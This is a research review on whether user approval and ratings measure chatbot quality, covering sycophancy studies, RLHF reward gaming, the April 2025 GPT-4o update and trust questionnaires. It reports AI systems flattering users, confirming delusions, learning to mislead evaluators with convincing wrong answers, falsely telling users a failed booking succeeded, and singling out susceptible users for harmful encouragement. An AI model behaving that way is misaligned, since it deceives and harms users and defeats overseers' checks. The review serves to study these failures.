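To illustrate how a conversation can lead someone astray, the researchers describe a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their beliefs about reality. It might press them into putting the economy first when they care more about the trees, which distorts their value judgement. Or they might be short of time and send in a comment that the chatbot wrote, although it misstates their position, which distorts their actions.

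Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion, because transcripts rarely show what users value or do next, and looked separately for signs that distortion had happened. They took 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and had software read them to protect privacy. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs was rated mild if Claude let a wrong statistic pass and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

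On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can matter because the later analysis depends on the line between mild and moderate. The small model also filtered out about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but under 1% of those on software.

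Severely distorted beliefs are so rare that average ratings would barely change even if every affected user noticed the distortion and clicked thumbs-down. An approval rate of 80%, for example, would fall only to 79.94%.

### Approval of risky conversations

The researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The table compares this baseline with approval of conversations where the software found moderate or severe potential for distortion, and of those where it also found signs that the distortion had occurred.

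| What the conversation could distort | Example | Approval where the software found potential | Approval where harm seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that a user's colleagues are spying on them | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
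| Actions | A user sends an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them, whatever the kind of distortion. When harm seemed to have occurred, they still approved if it affected their beliefs, but not if it affected their value judgements or actions.

The obvious explanation is that users discover some harms and not others. A person who sends a scripted message to an ex-partner gets a reply, or finds that they have been blocked. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users with distorted beliefs kept them. Some acted on them by cancelling subscriptions, confronting people or ending relationships, and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. These beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel, such as whether a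 colleague is plotting something, which users can't check directly.

Part of this difference also comes from how the researchers identified harm. They could often detect a harmful action only because the user came back and expressed regret, and a user who regrets taking advice will naturally rate it badly. A user who sends the message, loses the friend and never returns to the chat isn't counted as harmed. The result therefore shows that users give low ratings when they recognise a harm, but it doesn't show that they recognise most harmful actions.

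The evidence on value judgements is even weaker. The researchers found no case of actual harm to value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations, and when they were developing the detection software, they could not find a clear example to test it on.

### Reasons for caution about the ratings

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may do so mostly when an answer is unusually good or bad. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so someone might give a thumbs-up for a long, patient exchange without having any view on the one sentence that misled them.

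Timing could account for some of the gap. Monthly approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of conversations with potential for distortion rose too, especially after May 2025. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher, but the researchers compared them with one baseline for the whole period. That alone could put their approval rate up to about 4 points above the baseline. A comparison within each month would remove the problem. The subject of the conversation is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

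The most serious gap is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who ask a chatbot to take their side may give high ratings whatever it tells them.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with a preference model, which is software that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a distorting reply, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top-scoring answers did not much change the share of distorting ones. A preference model is not a user, but this result is weaker evidence than the raw thumbs ratings that people favour distorting answers.

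One of these prompts also shows how mild a "distorting" answer can be. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't concentrate and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one answer, the chatbot orders them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. The researchers' grader counted the first as a distortion of the user's actions, but it seems harmless, and a hungry person could reasonably prefer it.

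### Experiments with flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first posted in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026. They studied quarrels between people because AI models often take the user's side in them. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

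In the first two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined they had written such a post and read one reply, which either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial models do.

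The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
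| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing reply. An evaluator who looked only at quality, trust and whether people intended to return would have chosen the endorsing chatbot each time.

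In the second experiment, participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower than those who thought a person had, and trusted its integrity 1.09 points less. But the reply changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount. A low score on a trust questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer had little effect on what someone believes.

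Cheng and colleagues assume that the endorsing replies distorted people's judgement. For the imagined conflicts, they can cite the forum's verdict, though the forum had heard only one side. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, and some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as support. Without one, the results can't show whether people liked flattery or disliked criticism.

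In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with three personas of the same model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one mildly flattering and one extremely flattering. In tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate persona ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary chatbot 59.6% and the extreme flatterer 8.7%.

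In the first of their two user studies, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these chatbots. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate persona 0.78 points lower than the ordinary chatbot for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They rated the two flattering personas no higher than the ordinary chatbot, which already tended to agree with users. In the second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four chatbots, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between chatbots.

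The accuracy tests used other questions, and the question of a four-day week has no agreed correct answer, so these participants weren't choosing falsehood over truth. Naveed and Fain also didn't separate what the accurate persona said from how it said it.

### Agreement in preference data

Well before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering, researchers had suspected that people reward agreement. The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to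 crowdworkers preferring an answer.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. The team then had crowdworkers compare two replies to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, and their pride was not at stake because the misconceptions were not their own.

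In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. They had software judge how far each answer in HH-RLHF and two other collections agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

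| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly preferred answers that agreed with them. When two answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Much of this preference was harmless, because people liked hearing that they were right when they were.

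The exception is Chatbot Arena's large figure for invalid moral and personal claims. Arena's voters judged answers to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, took part in a project about differing values. People may be worse at marking down flattery when they are the ones being flattered, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

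Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that they were still often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but also colder. The rate of cold failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Naveed and Fain gave their accurate persona a similar instruction. If that instruction also made the chatbot colder, their participants may have been right to find it less respectful.

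### Support that users don't mistake for evidence

People can approve of a flattering answer without believing it. Someone who phones a loyal friend after an argument wants comfort, and usually knows that the friend would take their side regardless. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. One user said the chatbot's validation had helped someone's mental health.

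*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can take flattery into account. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more sycophantic one, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

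The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the gap to widen. Instead, the gap between the two groups was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chat. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

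Their explanation is that users learn from the content and discount the slant. If a teacher always marks essays two points too high, a student who knows this can subtract two. This stops working when the flattery exceeds what the student is used to, which fits the finding that the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less. It also fails if the teacher gives every essay full marks, because the student then learns nothing from the mark. Some ChatGPT users in the discussions complained that they no longer knew which praise to believe.

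People probably find it harder to discount what a chatbot says in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. An investor can check a chatbot's arithmetic, and its arguments may be new to them. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so its agreement adds little information but may still feel like a second opinion. Cheng and colleagues also made a different comparison, between a supportive chatbot and a critical one, so they can't tell whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

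The ratings are easier to reconcile, because people may dislike being told they are wrong without wanting more praise than chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants did not give higher ratings for extra flattery, and those in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred support to criticism. If this explanation is right, relying on users' approval would protect them from extreme flattery but not from the ordinary amount. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

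Low ratings can also be useful, even if high ones prove little. Suppose a company has 10,000 rated conversations with 80% approval, and 20 of them led a user to send a message they regretted. If 15 of those 20 users clicked thumbs-down, staff who read the roughly 2,000 conversations with a thumbs-down would find 15 of the 20 cases. If they read 2,000 at random, they would find about 4. Now suppose another 20 conversations left users with a false belief, and only 3 of those users clicked thumbs-down because the other 17 were pleased. Staff looking for these cases would do slightly better reading 2,000 conversations at random, since they would again find about 4.

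## What happens when a proxy becomes the training target?

Companies also use ratings to train their models, which is more likely to make a proxy unreliable than using it only for measurement. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people first rate or compare answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Even if ratings are a fair guide to ordinary answers, they can be a poor guide to the answers this process produces.

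### How selection overstates improvement

Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its surface appeal, which includes polish, warmth and length. The two are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. Usefulness has a variance of 1 and appeal has a variance of 3, so ratings have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

This rating is tolerable as a measure. Its correlation with usefulness is 0.5, and of two answers chosen at random, the higher-rated one is more useful two times in three. With enough votes, the rating would rank models correctly by usefulness if their answers were equally appealing on average.

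Now suppose a developer generates about 30 answers to every question and keeps the one with the highest rating, which will typically be about 4 above average. For answers with a given rating,

average usefulness = rating × 1/(1 + 3)

The selected answers are rated 4 points above average, but only 1 of those points reflects greater usefulness, and the other 3 reflect appeal. A developer who treated the rating as a measure of usefulness would expect four times the improvement that users get.

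Training has much the same effect without generating spare answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. With the bell curves above and a β of 1, average usefulness rises by 1 and average appeal by 3.

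This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The case is mild because usefulness still rises in the example and accounts for a quarter of any gain in the rating.

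In a worse case, training produces a kind of answer that used to be rare. If inventing a statistic adds 3 to an answer's appeal and takes 1 from its usefulness, the rating goes up by 2 while the answer gets worse. The original correlation of 0.5 doesn't reveal this problem when hardly any of the original answers contain invented statistics.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training will make a model agree more with users' false beliefs. For light training, with a reward that differs on average between agreeing and correcting answers,

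rise in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × gap

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training and the gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If p is 20%, the gap is 0.5 and β is 0.5, agreement rises by 4 percentage points. If p is only 1%, it rises by a quarter of a point, so a model that rarely gives in to a mistaken user is fairly safe from light training.

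Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user over replies that correct them. They used factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same reward can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on a large minority of questions while making it more truthful on the rest.

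### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model better at seeming right without making it right more often. They used two tasks with answer keys. In one, a small model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs, which had to pass an average of 34 tests per problem to count as correct.

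The training rewards imitated human approval and did not use the full answer keys. For the passages, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people (0.63).

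The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question, while students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dismissed recruits who blindly agreed with the model.

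| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time.

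The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to check, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. On the passages, the evidence the trained model made up was more convincing, and the model was less likely to contradict itself.

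These results come from people working under tight time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in the three minutes allowed, so readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues took the limits from earlier studies and did not test longer ones. People who vote on public websites are often in a similar hurry, but an editor or programmer with a whole afternoon might have caught many more of the errors.

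As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a correct reward, which the model earned only by choosing the right answer or passing all the tests. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flaws in the rewards caused the larger increase. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell, so an evaluator who judged the models by approval would have preferred the ones trained on the flawed rewards.

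### A repeat with a newer model

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the passage experiments. They describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which removed the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passage at all. When the information was missing and the reward model could not check the answer, the model being trained could gain little reward except by sounding convincing.

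Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned it, and that a company would treat it as a bug.

They reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the passage to both the model and the judge, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

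This shows that training on a preference-based reward can improve correctness when the judge has the relevant facts. It doesn't show whether people would still have approved more wrong answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not retrain the programming models. The software had cut about a third of the programming problems too, and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. These limits could partly explain the rise in errors from 31.3% to 45.7%, but nobody has measured their effect.

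*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from separate experiments. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the Marketplace test set, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

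OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Because the changes were made together, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the click-based reward.

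Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It gave more weight to the results and released the new version. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

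The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained partly on their clicks will do well in a trial judged by clicks. Claude's users also gave above-average approval to conversations that could mislead them.

In November 2025, The New York Times published a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, says that staff called the version HH and that users in the trial were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, but managers overruled them. The Decoder's summary adds that daily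 and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the Times is right that users also returned to HH more often, a longer-term measure would not have been enough by itself.

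OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the Times report, says the company had made the chatbot safer by November but asks whether this would hurt its growth.

Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o anyway. They protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day.

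### Rewards for longer chats and heart reactions

Chai Research, which runs an app where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained directly on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot generated four replies to each message and sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model had learned from past chats which replies kept people talking. Choosing replies this way lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%.

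In a 30-day trial with new users, the researchers compared three versions of the reward model with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most also produced the smallest gain in return visits, so a company that trained only for conversation length would have achieved less than half of the available gain.

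Star ratings were more useful for avoiding bad messages than for finding good ones. Users gave 84.3% of rated messages the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to avoid one-star messages lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one trained to favor four-star messages lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could have been due to chance.

Making users want to come back is close to the purpose of an entertainment app, so these gains may be mostly genuine. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the longer chats left people happier or lonelier.

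Meta tried a different signal, the heart that users of its chatbot can put on a reply, which they do about once in 1,000 messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. It worked very well as a measure for versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to get hearts. Across ten such versions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each one.

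The researchers then trained on the predicted hearts, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

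People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. After being trained to earn hearts, the chatbot said goodbye more often, and when hearts were given the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

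Users did give more hearts, as predicted, but hearts were a weak measure of answer quality. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. Chai and Meta had both chosen their signals as signs of satisfaction, but Chai's reward kept people talking while Meta's encouraged the chatbot to end the conversation.

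### Singling out susceptible users

Averages can hide a more serious failure, in which a chatbot treats most people well and a few badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen's experiments.) The four settings were personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

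Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the ticket-buying software failed, and users reacted badly when the chatbot admitted this. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded.

In the setting about personal problems, the researchers set up only 2% of the users to reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

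Suppose ordinary users approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 30% of the time, while susceptible users approve of sensible advice 50% of the time and harmful encouragement 100% of the time. Training a model to maximize approval would then favor giving sensible advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to susceptible ones, if the model can tell them apart.

| Policy | Average approval |
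|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 100% = 31.4% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 100% = 80.4% |

Targeting scores highest, but a company would see approval rise by only one point. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the targeting in Williams's experiment.

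The chatbot could recognise susceptible users because their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on it. The researchers report that targeting also emerged when the information did not describe them as gullible. Real conversations may contain fainter clues, or stronger ones if the chatbot has access to past chats. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

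The experiment used small, old models and no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

### Can other rewards and rules contain the problem?

In training, developers can combine approval with other rewards, check answers for correctness and write down how the model should behave. The earlier example suggests that combining rewards should help. Suppose a second score is usefulness plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The best combination gives it three times the weight of the rating. Answers that score two standard deviations above average on the combination are then 1.5 above average in usefulness, compared with 1.0 for the rating alone. But if the second score is biased towards appeal in exactly the same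 way as the rating, adding it doesn't help.

Meta's results give some support to mixing rewards. With the lower weight on hearts, users gave more of them, the helpfulness score fell only 4%, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. The version with the higher weight had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, so including them was not enough. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, so that a charming but unhelpful answer earns no credit for hearts, but they have not tested this. OpenAI's account also supports mixing rewards, since the company's main reward had kept sycophancy down until other changes weakened that reward's influence.

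The evidence for checking correctness is stronger. Wen's control improved accuracy by rewarding only correct answers, and the rerun with Llama 3.1 improved it by giving the judge the passage.

To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level before training. If agreeing answers always score 0.5 more than corrections, the penalty is 0.5. They have not tested their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The method needs software that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and training may favor answers that the software misclassifies.

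Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, including when that model worked from a written set of principles. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

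Written principles also need a test of whether models follow them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but nothing in the release process measured it.

Even a perfect check on correctness does not measure whether people can follow the answer. Wen's control model was rewarded for correct answers about the passages, but not for explaining them well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many readers chose "I'm not sure". Clark and colleagues suspect that a similar reward led to newer models' dense style.

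## Do people do better with the systems they trust and prefer?

A correct answer may be of little help to the person who reads it. Some researchers therefore measure how well people do a task with different AI systems and ask how much they trust and like each one. They can then check whether the system people prefer is also the one that helps them most.

### Spotting wrong advice about fat

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments run before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI system's judgment of whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on the plate. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either listed the main ingredients it had identified (rule-based) or showed four similar meals (example-based).

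In the first experiment, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the system's verdict, an artificial task of the kind often used to test explanations. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 got advice with explanations, 19 got advice alone and 18 got no advice. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
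|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system's verdict** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people predicting the system's verdict had to study the explanations, and found the lists of ingredients harder to work through. People judging the meals could just glance at the explanations.

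On the real task, people missed more of the system's errors with rules, the explanations they preferred, than with examples. But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the system was right 75% of the time. With examples, people were correct 78% of the time when the system was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives an overall accuracy of 74%. With rules, it was 73%. If the system had been right 95% of the time and people had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been 77% with examples and 79% with rules. People did three points better with rules when the system was right, but that difference could be due to chance, so this doesn't show that rules are better. It does mean that preferring rules was clearly a mistake only if errors are common or serious.

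Trust was a better guide to whether explanations helped at all. People who got explanations trusted the system more than people who got only its advice (3.56 vs. 3.17), found it more helpful, and judged more meals correctly (74% vs. 68%). People with no advice judged 46% correctly, slightly below chance.

The researchers repeated both experiments online and got the same main results. They also had 11 people judge meals in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred examples, as people had in the artificial task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Many said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with more of the wrong advice when they had examples. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests the results depend on how closely people study the explanations.

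### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Trust questionnaires cover a mixture of attitudes. The one in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) includes "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system." A person could agree with the second statement about a chatbot they have learned not to trust.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) introduced a questionnaire with two parts, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The reliance score comes from what people say about themselves, not from observed behaviour. Scores were higher among people who were more open to experience, extraverted and flexible in their thinking, and lower among more neurotic people. These links to personality don't show whether people with high scores follow more advice. *Adjust for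 Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes that people's trust in a particular system, reported just before their next decision, should be a better predictor. The paper measures reliance by how often people switch to the AI's answer after first giving a different one.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI help, people who reported more trust on a questionnaire agreed with the AI more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. A later paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the same figures, apparently from the same data, but describes the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance".

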